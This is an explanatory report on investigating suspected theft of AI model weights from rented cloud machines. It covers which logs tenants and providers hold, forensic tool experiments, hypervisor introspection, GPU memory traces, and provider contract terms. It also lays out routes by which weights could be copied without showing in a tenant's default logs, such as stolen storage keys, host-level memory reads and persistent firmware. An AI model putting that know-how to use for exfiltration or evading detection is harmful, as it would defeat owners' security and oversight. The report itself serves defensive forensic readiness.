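# Investigating security incidents on rented cloud compute when the provider controls the hardware

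## What a tenant can and cannot see on rented machines

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A provider owns or operates the machines in its data centres, and a tenant pays to run its own software on them, usually without ever seeing them. Most companies that train and run AI models work this way, so their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, sit on equipment that someone else controls. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

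When such a company suspects a break-in, it wants to find out who got in, what they touched and whether they took any data. Digital forensics is the work of answering these questions from the traces that computers leave behind. In a company's own server room, investigators have full control over the router logs, process logs and disks, according to *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Science Challenges* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2020), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a cloud, the provider and the tenant each control part of this evidence, and how much each controls depends on what the tenant has rented.

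### Managed service, virtual machine, bare metal

In a managed service, the provider runs nearly everything, and the tenant uploads data or sends requests. Examples include storage services that hold weight files and services that run a customer's model behind a web address. A virtual machine is a share of a host, a physical server that the provider divides among several customers with a program called a hypervisor. To the tenant it looks like a complete computer, and the tenant installs its own operating system on it. A bare metal tenant rents a whole physical server without a hypervisor. The provider still controls the building, the network and the management controller, a small separate computer on the server board through which it can restart, reinstall or inspect the machine.

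*Cloud Forensics* (Zawoad and Hasan, 2013) charts how much control customers have at each level of cloud service. Customers who rent a virtual machine control the operating system and whatever runs on it, and can give an investigator an image of the entire virtual machine, but those who use a finished application have to ask the provider for its logs. *Exploring Cloud Incidents* (2016), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes access to the underlying machine in managed services as highly limited or almost impossible.

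A tenant can also be a provider, as when a hosting platform rents machines from one company and sells AI services on them. Herman and colleagues give the example of an email company that keeps its logs with a second firm, which stores them on a third firm's infrastructure. An investigator has to follow the chain through every company, each with its own staff, contract and log format.

### The layers and their evidence

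A rented machine produces evidence at every level, from the building up to the application. The table covers a virtual machine and shows where bare metal or a managed service differs.

| Layer | Evidence it produces | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Door records, camera footage, notes of who replaced which disk | Provider | As long as the provider chooses |
| Server hardware, firmware, management controller | The disks themselves, firmware versions, the controller's event log | Provider, on bare metal too | Disk contents until erasure or reuse; the event log until it fills or someone clears it |
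| Network | Records of connections and traffic volumes, sometimes full captures | Provider; the tenant can get connection records for its own virtual network | The tenant's records begin when it switches them on |
| Host system and hypervisor | Staff logins to the host, starts and moves of virtual machines, host memory | Provider; on bare metal there is no hypervisor, and the tenant runs the system on the server | Logs as long as the provider chooses; memory until power-off |
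| Control plane (the interface for creating, changing and deleting rented resources) | Who gave which command, when and from where | Provider writes it, tenant can read it | Months by default |
| Storage service | Who read or wrote which file | Provider writes it, tenant can read it after switching it on | Often nothing by default |
| Tenant's operating system | Logins, running programs, system logs, contents of memory | Tenant; in a managed service, the provider | Memory until power-off; logs until someone deletes the machine, unless the tenant copies them elsewhere |
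| Application | Requests, errors, use of the model | Tenant; in a managed service, partly the provider | As long as whoever keeps it chooses |

A thief with a stolen password uses both the control plane and the storage service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps an audit log named CloudTrail. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* says that every customer gets, by default, a searchable record of the past 90 days of management events, such as creating a virtual machine or deleting a user account. Nobody can edit this record.

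AWS's *Logging data events* classes reading and writing stored files as data events, which CloudTrail leaves out unless the customer adds them at extra cost. AWS confirms in a help article that data events do not appear in the default history. So if a tenant has kept the standard settings, someone can download its entire weights file without leaving an entry in CloudTrail.

A tenant who pays for the extra log can still miss a theft. In one example in AWS's documentation, a customer logs a single storage container, so an upload to a second container goes unrecorded. In another, the customer logs only writes, a setting that would not record a thief copying weights, because copying only reads them.

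Google's defaults look similar. Google Cloud stores records of administrative actions for 400 days, and the customer cannot change this period. It does not record who reads stored data until the customer enables that logging, according to the security company Trend Micro. For logs whose retention period the customer can choose, Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* gives a range of 1 to 3,650 days.

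Tenants also need to enable network logs before an incident, because the logs don't cover earlier activity. The AWS *Security Incident Response Guide* (2025) recommends that customers switch on flow logs, which list the connections in and out of their virtual network, and logs of the domain names their machines look up. It treats these and CloudTrail as the basic set of logs for any investigation. It says customers generally keep 3 to 12 months of logs ready to search.

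Tenants have to ask the provider for records from the layers below their own operating system. TechTarget's *Plan ahead to reduce cloud forensics challenges*, an article for security teams, suggests raising this before signing a contract and requesting logs of access to hypervisor hosts, logs of the virtualization management platform, network captures, records from the edge of the provider's network, and billing records. How much of this a provider will actually hand over depends on the contract.

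### Shared responsibility

Providers describe the division of security work as "shared responsibility". Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS runs and secures everything beneath the customer's operating system on a virtual machine, from the virtualization layer and the host's operating system down to the building. The customer patches its own operating system, looks after its applications and configures the firewall that AWS supplies. With a managed storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages only its data, encryption options and access permissions.

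The shared responsibility model is about prevention, but responsibility for investigation is divided in the same way. AWS tells customers that their options for responding to an incident change as their share of the responsibility changes. According to its guide, "You can't plug into a server," so data for an investigation comes over the network, through the provider's interfaces. Under the documentation for AWS Config, a service that tracks configuration changes, AWS handles incidents in the service itself and the customer handles incidents on its own side. Even the emergency team that AWS offers to customers under attack works on the customer's side, using service logs.

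The party responsible for securing a layer is usually also the one able to investigate it. This is reasonable for most incidents, because the people who run a layer understand it and have its logs, and letting one tenant search a shared host would expose the other tenants on it. ENISA reports that outside investigators collect evidence together with the provider's staff and may not touch or operate the provider's machines themselves.

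Shared responsibility works badly when the provider may be at fault, because the provider then holds the evidence, decides how hard to look and chooses what to tell the tenant. Shared responsibility does not itself entitle the tenant to the results, so that right has to come from a contract or from law. Tenants commonly get documents instead of an inspection. AWS, for example, refers customers to its control and compliance documents so that they can do their own evaluation. Assurance reports, in which an outside auditor assesses a provider's controls, are documents of this kind. Such a report can give some confidence that the provider generally logs staff access to hosts, but it will not show who logged in to a particular host on a given night.

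A tenant can see more on a bare-metal server than on a virtual machine, but not everything. With no hypervisor underneath, the tenant can examine the disks and memory as its own operating system presents them. It cannot examine the management controller, because the controller runs separately from that operating system and the provider holds its passwords and log.

### Where the weights sit and who could copy them

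A model in use exists in several places at once. The master files lie in a storage service or on network disks, often in many versions, because training jobs save their progress at intervals. Servers may keep copies on local disks so that they can restart quickly. During loading the weights pass through the host's main memory, and while the model runs they occupy the memory of the GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. A very large model spreads over several GPUs, and a company with many users runs many complete copies side by side. Encryption protects the files in storage, but an ordinary GPU computes on the decrypted numbers. (Confidential computing, which encrypts memory as well, narrows that gap.)

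An outsider with stolen credentials logs in the same way a legitimate user does. AWS points out that cloud credentials work from outside the company's own network, and CloudTrail records where each management command came from. A tenant has the best chance of catching this kind of attacker alone, because the traces are in logs it can read, if it switched them on. But a username doesn't establish who was using it, which Herman and colleagues list among the standing problems of cloud forensics. A dishonest employee of the tenant and a stranger using that employee's key can leave much the same log entries.

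An attacker who is another tenant must first break the isolation between customers. One way is to escape from a virtual machine into the hypervisor and from there into a neighbour's machine, which Herman and colleagues list as a known danger. This leaves traces mostly on the host, on the provider's side. Another way is to exploit a flaw in the provider's management portal to take over another customer's resources, in which case the victim may see strange commands in its control-plane log. Renting bare metal removes the hypervisor route, but servers pass from one tenant to the next, and changes an earlier tenant made to the firmware could remain.

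The provider's own staff can access hosts without breaking in, because their job includes logging in to hosts to repair them, replacing disks and using the management controller. A technician who abuses that access leaves traces in door records, host login records and controller logs, all of which the provider holds.

A state can act through the provider, by legal order or by pressure. Technically this looks like the previous case, because the provider's people or systems do the copying. The difference is that the provider may know exactly what happened and be under an order not to tell the tenant. If a state's hackers steal a password from abroad, the evidence looks the same as it would for any other outsider.

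### One terabyte

Suppose a tenant's model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The tenant suspects that someone has copied them but does not know who or how.

Copying the 8 trillion bits takes a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. The faster copy makes an obvious spike in any traffic graph, but it could finish before anyone reads the alert. The slower copy uses a hundredth of a 10-gigabit link, which is easy to overlook on a machine that sends backups and training data all day, and a patient thief could spread it over weeks.

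What the tenant can find depends on the route the stolen weights took. If the thief logged in to one of the tenant's machines and sent the weights out from there, the flow logs would record a terabyte of outgoing traffic to one or more unfamiliar addresses. If the thief used a stolen key to download the files directly from the storage service, the traffic would never cross the tenant's virtual network, so the flow logs would not record it and only a log of file reads would. If the provider charges for outgoing data, the bill would include an extra terabyte, though a large tenant might well fail to notice.

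A tenant's logs contain no network trace when someone reads a virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor and copies it from the host, because the copy leaves over the provider's own network. They also contain none when someone removes a disk and carries it away. At most, the tenant notices that a machine restarted or a disk failed, and both often happen for ordinary reasons.

Clean logs are therefore evidence against only some of the routes. If the tenant kept complete flow logs and a complete log of file reads, and can explain every large transfer in them, it can more or less rule out a thief who came through its own machines or the storage service's normal interface. These logs would not show a theft through the host or from a removed disk. Logs also expire, so a tenant that relies on Amazon's default history and becomes suspicious in the fourth month has already lost the first month's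 records.

### The obstacles NIST lists

The 2020 NIST report by Herman and colleagues is the fullest catalogue of these difficulties. Its working group searched the literature, took suggestions from people in government, industry and universities, and first circulated a draft in 2014. The report lists 62 challenges in nine groups: architecture, data collection, analysis, anti-forensics (deliberate attempts to mislead investigators), first responders, role management, law, standards and training. The list is in no particular order and the report does not measure how often each problem occurs, so a tenant can use it as a checklist but not to tell which problem would hurt them most.

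Several entries apply to the missing terabyte. Customers in every form of cloud service have reduced access to forensic data and generally know little or nothing about where their data is physically stored. Once someone deletes a virtual machine, investigators cannot tell whether any of its contents are recoverable. Timestamps in the tenant's and provider's logs must also agree, including their time zones, before investigators can connect a 13-minute burst of traffic in the tenant's log with a login in the provider's.

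When an incident happens on the provider's side, the provider is the first responder, and Herman and colleagues warn that it may prioritize restoring service over preserving evidence. It may start its own inquiry without protecting the traces. In more severe cases, it may not report the incident or may refuse to cooperate, for fear of damaging its reputation. Even a willing provider may have too few staff to answer every request, and the contract may not require the provider to keep evidence or to produce it by any deadline.

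In 2016, most of a small group of experts interviewed by ENISA agreed that legal and organisational challenges in these investigations had almost always mattered more than technical ones. Some of their complaints are now outdated. For example, ENISA wrote that providers did not include the logging of network addresses in their services, but customers can now switch it on. They also complained that most contracts leave out forensic help, a problem that better software does not fix.

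In NIST's second document, *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture*, Herman, Iorga and colleagues (2024) turn the catalogue into a planning tool. They pair each of the 62 challenges with each of 347 functions that a cloud system may contain, taken from an industry group's standard model. For each of the 21,514 pairs, they mark yes or no for whether removing the challenge would make the function easier to investigate. To keep the table usable, they mostly match technical challenges with technical functions, and legal or organisational challenges with functions of the same kind, so the table understates how badly a missing contract term can damage a technical investigation. The aim is what NIST (2024) calls forensic readiness, the ability to collect evidence quickly and cheaply because someone dealt with the known obstacles in advance. The intended audiences include customers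 choosing cloud services.

In one example in the document, an intruder deletes the log entries that would reveal the intrusion. To prepare for this, Herman and colleagues suggest digitally signed digests. The logging system computes a short fingerprint of each log file and signs it, so that if the file is changed later, it no longer matches the fingerprint. This works well against an intruder who has taken over the tenant's account. It protects much less against a provider that writes the log and holds the signing key, because checking the signature does not reveal events that were never recorded.

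The same worry applies to memory, which may hold the only trace of a program that was never saved to disk. An investigator who copies a running machine's memory from the inside has to load a program into that memory, which changes its contents. Herman and colleagues add that malicious software already on the machine can give the tool false data, and that no third party can check the copy later because the original memory will have changed. According to ENISA, a collection tool that runs inside the tenant's system is reliable only if the tenant's operating system, the virtualization layer, the host's operating system, the hardware and the network can all be trusted, and on a virtual machine the tenant controls only the first of these.

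## Experiments in collecting evidence from a rented machine

Investigators copy the disk and memory of an ordinary office computer with off-the-shelf programs. Dykstra and Sherman (2012), in *Acquiring forensic evidence from infrastructure-as-a-service cloud computing*, tested whether the same programs work on a machine that the investigator can't physically access. They rented a Windows virtual machine with a 30 GB disk from Amazon, turned it into a small web server, created some pages, deleted some files and then broke in through a web vulnerability. They did the same to a physical Dell workstation to compare what the programs found on each.

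EnCase and FTK, the two best-known tools, install a small agent on the suspect machine that sends copies of the disk and memory back over the internet. Both tools worked, and the researchers used the copies to reconstruct a correct timeline, including the installation of the web server and the pages they had created and deleted. Three smaller programs, Fastdump, Memoryze and FTK Imager, also copied the memory, and FTK Imager copied the disk as well.

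They also tried collecting evidence from outside the guest, meaning the tenant's own operating system and everything in it. They injected the EnCase and FTK agents into a running guest from the hypervisor. Amazon's customers can't do this, so the researchers built a small cloud of their own for the test. Finally, they posted an empty hard drive to Amazon and had its staff load the data onto it.

| Method | Hours | What has to be honest for the result to be right |
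|---|---|---|
| EnCase or FTK agent inside the guest | 12 | Guest system, hypervisor, host system, hardware, network |
| Memory tools inside the guest | 2 | The same five |
| Disk copied from a second, clean rented machine | 14 | The clean machine's system, hypervisor, host system, hardware, network |
| Agent injected from the hypervisor | 1 | Hypervisor, host system, hardware, network |
| Amazon's export onto a posted drive | 120 | Amazon's technician, hardware and software |

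The times are of little use today. They mostly reflect a university's internet connection in 2012, and the posted drive spent 116 of its 120 hours in transit. Every method succeeded, but nobody was trying to fool the tools. Dykstra and Sherman also assumed that the machine still existed when the investigation began and that Amazon supplied correct data. So they showed that the tools run in a cloud and give correct results when the layers beneath them work correctly.

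The last column of the table comes from their model of trust. They divide a rented machine into six layers, from top to bottom: application, guest operating system, hypervisor, host operating system, hardware and network. Trusting evidence from one layer requires trusting that layer and all those below it. An agent in the guest requires trust in five layers, a copy of the virtual disk taken by the host's operating system in three, and a capture of network traffic in the network alone. They therefore prefer to collect evidence from the lower layers, and they advise collecting at several layers and comparing the results. For instance, if a program is missing from the guest's own list of running programs but visible from the hypervisor, something is hiding it.

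This model counts layers regardless of who runs them. Collecting evidence at a lower layer removes the need to trust the guest system, which helps a great deal if an intruder has taken over that system. It doesn't help a tenant who suspects the provider's staff, because the provider controls every remaining layer. Dykstra and Sherman acknowledge that when the provider is the criminal, its forensic service is also suspect and investigators need another method, but don't propose one.

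For other cases they recommend the control plane, which would let a customer download disk images, logs and network captures from beneath the guest without waiting for a technician. The customer would then also have to trust the web interface, which intruders can attack. They advise against using EnCase and FTK remotely in a cloud, although both had worked, because those tools depend on too many layers.

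### What a snapshot depends on

A disk snapshot is the closest most tenants can come to following that recommendation. The tenant requests the snapshot through the control plane, and the provider's storage software copies the blocks of the virtual disk. The tenant then attaches the copy to a clean machine and examines it there. An intruder who controls the original machine's operating system can't tamper with the copying, because it doesn't run on that machine.

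The provider's software, however, handles every byte. If it skips a block, returns an old version or substitutes something else, whether through a bug or on purpose, the tenant has no other way to read the disk and detect the difference. Forensic examiners normally verify a copy by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for both the original disk and the copy. Dykstra and Sherman couldn't do that at Amazon, which supplied no checksums of the original volumes. They could hash the copy before and after transfer, but that shows only that it didn't change in transit. Of their three experiments, they could verify the copy only in the one on their own small cloud, where they had access to the physical disk.

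If the provider publishes checksums, the tenant can detect accidental damage, but the same software produces both the data and the checksum. This hardly matters when a tenant is investigating a stolen password or its own dishonest employee, since neither the thief nor the employee can usually alter the provider's storage system, and a snapshot is about the best evidence available. A suspect who works for the provider or has broken into the host, however, may control the software that makes the copy and its checksum.

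Memory is harder to copy than a disk because it changes constantly. Rzepka, Ottmann and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario-based Quality Assessment of Memory Acquisition Tools and its Investigative Implications*, compared four tools that copy a machine's memory while it runs. They counted causal inconsistencies, places where the copy contains an effect without its cause because the machine kept working during the copying. In a test that involved opening a picture file, the average copy had between 11 and 41 of these. The picture appeared in 99 of 100 copies made with Magnet's tool, compared with 49 for the tools from Belkasoft and FTK and 45 for WinPmem. Magnet's tool also had the most inconsistencies, so a copy with fewer inconsistencies is not necessarily more complete. Failing to find something in a single memory image is therefore weak evidence that it was not there. Memory is still worth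 copying because, as Rzepka and colleagues point out, it can contain passwords and encryption keys.

Some methods bypass the operating system. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) describes reading memory through a hardware connection such as PCIe or Thunderbolt, and "cold boot" techniques, which work because memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off. Both require someone at the server, so a tenant would have to ask the provider. Despite the risk of forged data, the same paper rates memory forensics among the most effective approaches in practice. Even an unexpected absence of evidence can be informative when investigators compare it with the disk, network traffic and logs.

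### Reading a guest's memory from the hypervisor

Virtual machine introspection means examining a guest from the hypervisor while the guest runs. It avoids the main weakness of the tools above, since nothing has to run inside the suspect system. Urias, Stout and colleagues, in *Hypervisor Assisted Forensics and Incident Response in the Cloud*, describe a tool called KVMi that they built at Sandia National Laboratories in the US. It works with KVM, a widely used hypervisor that is part of Linux, and it examines Windows guests. It works roughly as follows:

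1. A guest normally runs directly on the processor. When it does something the hypervisor has to handle, such as accessing certain control registers, the processor pauses the guest and passes control to the hypervisor.
2. An operator loads KVMi into the host's Linux kernel, where it intercepts these pauses. From then on KVMi gets control whenever the guest stops.
3. KVMi identifies the guest's operating system and finds where that system keeps its important tables, such as the list of running programs. Without this step the hypervisor has access to all the guest's memory but no idea what the bytes mean.
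4. KVMi marks chosen regions of the guest's memory, so that reading, writing or executing them also causes a pause.
5. At each pause it copies the data it wants into a buffer on the host and lets the guest continue. An investigator can read the buffer later without holding up the guest.

The researchers first tested whether a guest could notice KVMi extracting a file. They had 1, 10 and then 25 virtual machines on one host download the same PDF 30 times each, with and without extraction. The difference in download time was negligible, and checksums confirmed that the extracted file was identical to the original. KVMi also captured the file before the guest encrypted it to store it on disk.

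In the second test, the researchers staged a break-in. A user visited a malicious page, and the attacker took over the machine through the browser. The attacker then moved into a harmless-looking Notepad process, uploaded a program, copied a file out, collected passwords and used them to log in to the network's central login server. The researchers combined KVMi's logs with network logs to follow the attack in real time, and they also obtained the uploaded program for inspection. In the last test, they matched network connections to the specific program and virtual machine that made them, which a flow log can't do because it records addresses, not programs.

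These are good results, but they come from a small study in which the investigators also carried out the attacks and knew what to look for. The timing test covered only one kind of activity, so a suspicious intruder might still be able to detect the tool. Most AI servers run Linux, and Urias and colleagues left support for other guest systems to future work. They also didn't examine GPU memory.

A tenant can't do any of this on a virtual machine, because KVMi needs hypervisor privileges, which belong to the provider. A bare-metal tenant can install its own hypervisor and inspect the guests running on it, but this doesn't let it inspect the hardware or firmware underneath. Tenants should also want limits on providers' use of KVMi, because it can change files in a guest's memory and run code in the guest without anyone logging in, and its developers were working on extracting encryption keys.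 A dishonest technician could use such a tool to copy model weights. Urias and colleagues write that the biggest threat to sensitive data may come from people inside the data centre, and they recommend background checks and strict limits on who may use the tool.

Some providers have tried to prevent their own staff from reading customers' memory. AWS (2026) tells customers that Nitro, its current server design, has no mechanism for any person or system to log in to a host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, dates this policy of "zero operator access" to Nitro's launch in 2017. If the policy holds, a technician can't read a tenant's memory through the host, but AWS also can't perform introspection for an investigator, even at the tenant's request. Memory encryption, which confidential computing provides, has much the same effect.

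### GPU memory

The most valuable memory for an AI company is on the GPUs, but forensic methods for it are primitive. Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024) found in *A step in a new direction* that most GPU forensics research dated from 2015 or earlier.

They worked only with main memory, where Nvidia's driver keeps records about the GPU, and wrote extensions to Volatility, a standard program for analysing memory images, to locate these records. The most useful record is an accounting list with the process number, start time and end time of programs that used the GPU, including programs that have since finished. On a server that should run only one model, an unfamiliar entry would be worth investigating. The list is off by default in Nvidia's closed-source driver, and there was no way to turn it on in the open-source version. This is another record that a tenant has to enable before an incident,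 if possible.

Bowen and colleagues left copying the GPU's own memory to future work. Earlier tools for copying it ran as ordinary programs and altered the memory they were supposed to preserve. For a 2015 forensics competition, Nvidia wrote a patch that copied the memory from inside the kernel, but it worked with only one version of the driver.

Little forensic research has followed. The 2025 and 2026 work on GPU memory is mainly about theft and how to prevent it, and investigators have to borrow from it. According to *CloakLM* (2026), machine-learning software places weights in large contiguous blocks that stay in GPU memory and that the GPU reads repeatedly in a predictable order. An investigator or a thief with a full copy of that memory would therefore have a fair idea of where to find the weights.

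*GPUBreach* (2026) shows that such a copy can reveal which family a model belongs to. The researchers computed simple statistics for each layer of several open models, such as the mean and the fraction of zeros, and compared these fingerprints with weights dumped from GPU memory. Models from the same family scored above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical, and different families scored far lower. This would help an investigator work out what an unknown file of numbers is, but it wouldn't establish whose model it is. Llama 2 and two fine-tuned versions of it all scored 0.99, so a company that had fine-tuned Llama 2 would need to compare the weights directly to prove that the stolen copy was its own.

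The theft method in *GPUBreach* assumes that attacker and victim share one GPU, whereas a company serving a large model usually has whole GPUs to itself. The method also relies on Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by accessing it in certain patterns. Tom's Hardware reported that researchers testing related attacks had succeeded only against GDDR6 memory, not the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU uses another type, HBM.

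Main memory can also hold traces of GPU work. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent a language model prompts containing unique markers and then searched the server's main memory. Although the model ran on the GPU, they found nine markers right after a request. After two more requests, they found all sixteen that they had inserted. Once they shut down the model server, they found none in the regions that had belonged to it. This does not prove that the markers were erased, because memory released by a program may keep its old contents in the chips until something overwrites them, and the search did not check for such remnants.

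In the past, quite a lot of data in GPU memory could survive a change of user. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes several cases in which one program recovered another's data, including images, because the GPU had not cleared its memory. Manufacturers have since patched many of these flaws. A later flaw, LeftoverLocals, exposed fragments of other users' language-model sessions through a small working memory that some GPUs did not clear. ITPro reported that Nvidia's and Intel's GPUs already cleared this memory.

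*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent account of clearing GPU memory, based on an H100 in confidential mode. When a program frees GPU memory, the driver sends the GPU a signed command to overwrite it, and a security processor on the GPU checks the signature before carrying out the command. Someone who controls the host can't forge the command, but can watch the process and tamper with the signal that announces completion. The driver might therefore register the wipe as finished when it wasn't.

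This work doesn't establish what an ordinary data-centre GPU still holds after a restart, or after a provider has reassigned it. A tenant investigating an incident should probably assume that a restart destroys any evidence in GPU memory, and collect that evidence before restarting. When it returns a server, it probably shouldn't assume that its weights are gone unless the provider explains how it clears the GPUs. Thorough wiping protects one tenant's weights from the next, but it also removes the traces of a theft.

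### Intrusions that begin below the tenant's system

In the cases so far, the tenant had a suspect machine to examine. When an intruder starts from the host or the hardware, the tenant's machine may contain no evidence of the intrusion.

The best-documented case is L1TF Reloaded, a 2025 demonstration by VUSec, a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, combined two processor weaknesses known since 2018, both of which the industry considered under control. The group rented virtual machines from Amazon and Google through ordinary accounts. On Google Cloud, their machine read the private key of a web server in another virtual machine on the same host. The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs and took 14.2 hours on average. When other machines on the host generated heavy traffic, it succeeded in all 10 runs. The researchers attacked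 only their own machines, on hosts reserved for them, but both companies confirmed that shared hosts run the same hardware and software.

The same method recovered less data at Amazon. It read enough host data to reveal that two other virtual machines existed, but nothing from inside them. Amazon keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's address space, so the method can't make the hypervisor load that memory.

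The attack mainly threatens small secrets, such as passwords and access keys, because it read only about one byte per second. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would take more than 30,000 years to read, but a key takes minutes once the attacker has found it. If the key opens the storage service, the attacker can then download the weights like a legitimate user. The tenant's log of file reads, if there is one, would record the use of a valid key but not how anyone obtained it.

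The attack leaves no log entry in the victim's machine. Hertogh and colleagues worked on Amazon's and Google's clouds for several months and told both companies in advance which machines they would target and when. Both companies reported that their monitoring, including a system Google had run since 2018 to watch for some attacks of this class, never detected the attack. A provider could still produce its record of which customers' machines shared a host at the time. That record would at least give a tenant with an unexplained stolen key a list of neighbours to rule out, but only the provider has it.

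Google agreed that the attack was a direct threat to its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) quotes Google as saying it had applied fixes to the affected systems. Hertogh and colleagues add that it deployed a broader defence that keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach most of the time. Replying for Amazon, Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on Nitro was not at risk and that they needed to do nothing. CyberScoop reported that Amazon, which had sponsored part of the work, also called it "impressive".

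Amazon's reply agrees with the experiment about customers' data, but VUSec's disclosure report also judged that the leak of host data had weakened the security of Amazon's system. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that two customers' machines can never share the processor's innermost caches. L1TF Reloaded doesn't contradict this, because it obtained data through the hypervisor. Intel has fixed one of the two weaknesses, called L1TF, in the hardware of newer processors, so a tenant on a recent GPU server is probably safe from this attack. Patches don't reveal past attacks, however, and if someone used the method before the researchers made it public in August 2025, the victims are unlikely ever to find out.

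Flaws in GPU containers are more ordinary, and exploiting them leaves more evidence. A container is a packaged program that shares an operating system kernel with other containers on the same machine. In September 2024 the cloud security company Wiz reported a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a GPU. A malicious container could use the flaw to break out and reach all the files on the machine, including those of other containers. Nvidia fixed it, and in July 2025 Wiz reported another flaw in the toolkit that had a similar effect, which it named NVIDIAScape. Wiz was most worried about AI services that run containers from many customers on shared GPU machines.

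An intruder has to start a container before escaping from it, so there is usually a stored container image, a record of the start, and then unexpected programs or file accesses outside the container. A tenant that runs containers on its own virtual machine can search for these traces itself, and a disk snapshot would preserve some of them. On a hosting platform, where the victim has only a container, the evidence is on the platform's machine, and the victim's container may look normal. If the platform rents that machine, the company it rents from might be able to take an independent image from the hypervisor, which would be valuable if the intruder had deleted the platform's logs.

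A bare-metal server isn't shared with other customers, but changes made by a previous tenant can remain on it. In February 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium published a finding called Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, made a tiny harmless change to the firmware of the management controller and added an extra user account to the controller. They then returned the server and rented it again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account, but the altered firmware was still there. An attacker could have left malicious firmware in the controller that would survive any reinstallation of the operating system and affect whoever rented the server next.

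The evidence in this case is the controller's firmware and log. The next tenant would struggle to find it, because tampered firmware can report a false version number and the tenant's disk and memory images don't include the controller. The provider can read the firmware chip directly and compare its contents with the manufacturer's original. IBM responded by rewriting the controller's firmware on every server before passing it on, even where the firmware reported that it was up to date, and by erasing the logs and changing the passwords. This protects the next tenant, but unless IBM copies the firmware and logs first, it also destroys the evidence that a tenant would need if they became suspicious after returning a server.

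## The standard terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Very large tenants can negotiate what a provider owes them after an incident, as OpenAI and Meta did with CoreWeave, but most tenants accept the provider's standard terms.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each divide their standard terms among several documents. A general agreement covers payment, conduct and liability. A data processing addendum, which exists mainly to satisfy privacy law, covers security incidents and audits. AWS (2025) publishes one for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud inside the EU. Microsoft (2025) uses a single addendum for nearly all its products, and Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* covers Google's cloud.

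| | Amazon (European Sovereign Cloud) | Microsoft (April 2025) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Personal data the customer uploads | All data and software the customer provides through the service | All customer data |
| What counts as an incident | A breach of AWS's security that leads to loss or alteration of the data, or to unauthorised access | A breach of security with the same results while Microsoft processes the data | A breach of Google's security with the same results on systems Google controls |
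| Deadline for notice | No undue delay once AWS is aware | Promptly, without undue delay | Promptly, without undue delay |
| What the customer learns | What AWS is able to disclose | "Detailed information" from Microsoft's investigation | Nature of the incident, affected resources, countermeasures, advice, a contact |
| Further help | Information for notifying regulators and individuals | Reasonable efforts to help with notifications the law requires | Reasonable help with duties under privacy law |
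| Inspection | Customer instructs AWS to carry out its usual external audit | By an accredited outside firm, where data protection law demands more than reports | Where privacy law requires it |
| Who pays for an inspection | AWS, for its usual audit | Customer, including for Microsoft's time | Customer pays its own auditor, and Google may add a fee |

The wording can change. *What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To* (Sharp, 2026) lists a September 2025 edition of Microsoft's addendum as current. Until they renew, Microsoft's customers keep the edition that applied when they subscribed, so the April edition may still apply to some of them. AWS can change its customer agreement at any time by posting a new version.

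### Stolen weights and personal data

If someone broke into a host and copied only a tenant's weights, Microsoft and Google would have to tell the tenant once they knew, because their definitions of an incident cover all kinds of customer data. Weights that a tenant trains in the cloud are created on the provider's machines rather than uploaded, but they probably still count as customer data because the tenant's software saves them there. An earlier version of Google's terms, the *Data Processing and Security Terms (Customers)*, covers whatever a customer provides "via the Services".

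Amazon's duty is narrower. Its sovereign cloud addendum defines "Customer Data" as personal data, so the theft of any other data is not a "Security Incident". Customers elsewhere have a general addendum. AWS says it applies worldwide whenever customers process personal data, and the AWS service terms make it part of the contract on the same condition.

Model weights usually aren't personal data, but some cases are borderline. People can sometimes extract personal details from a model trained on them, and European regulators have said that such a model is not automatically anonymous. A tenant could argue to Amazon that its weights are personal data, but the provider's logs would be expiring during the dispute. The tenant would have a stronger case if the thief had also reached its users' prompts, which often contain names and other personal details.

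If no personal data is involved, the tenant has to rely on Amazon's customer agreement. In it, AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, and promises not to look at or disclose that content except to run the service or obey the law. Neither promise requires AWS to report a break-in. Amazon might well report one anyway, since a customer that learned of it from someone else would probably leave.

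### What triggers a notice

Theft using a stolen password or key, the most common kind, may not trigger a notice from Amazon or Google. Both define an incident as a breach of the provider's own security, and a thief who logs in with a tenant's valid key hasn't breached it. Microsoft's definition refers to "a breach of security" without specifying whose, so a tenant could argue that it covers the use of stolen passwords. Microsoft also requires customers to tell it promptly about any possible misuse of their accounts.

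AWS's customer agreement makes the tenant responsible for everything that happens under its account, whoever does it, except where AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. A tenant that blames AWS therefore has to show that AWS broke the agreement, but AWS holds most of the records that could be used as evidence. Even a tenant that wins may recover little, because the agreement excludes liability for lost profits and the value of the tenant's content, and limits other damages to what the tenant paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. For tenants in the EU, these limits don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

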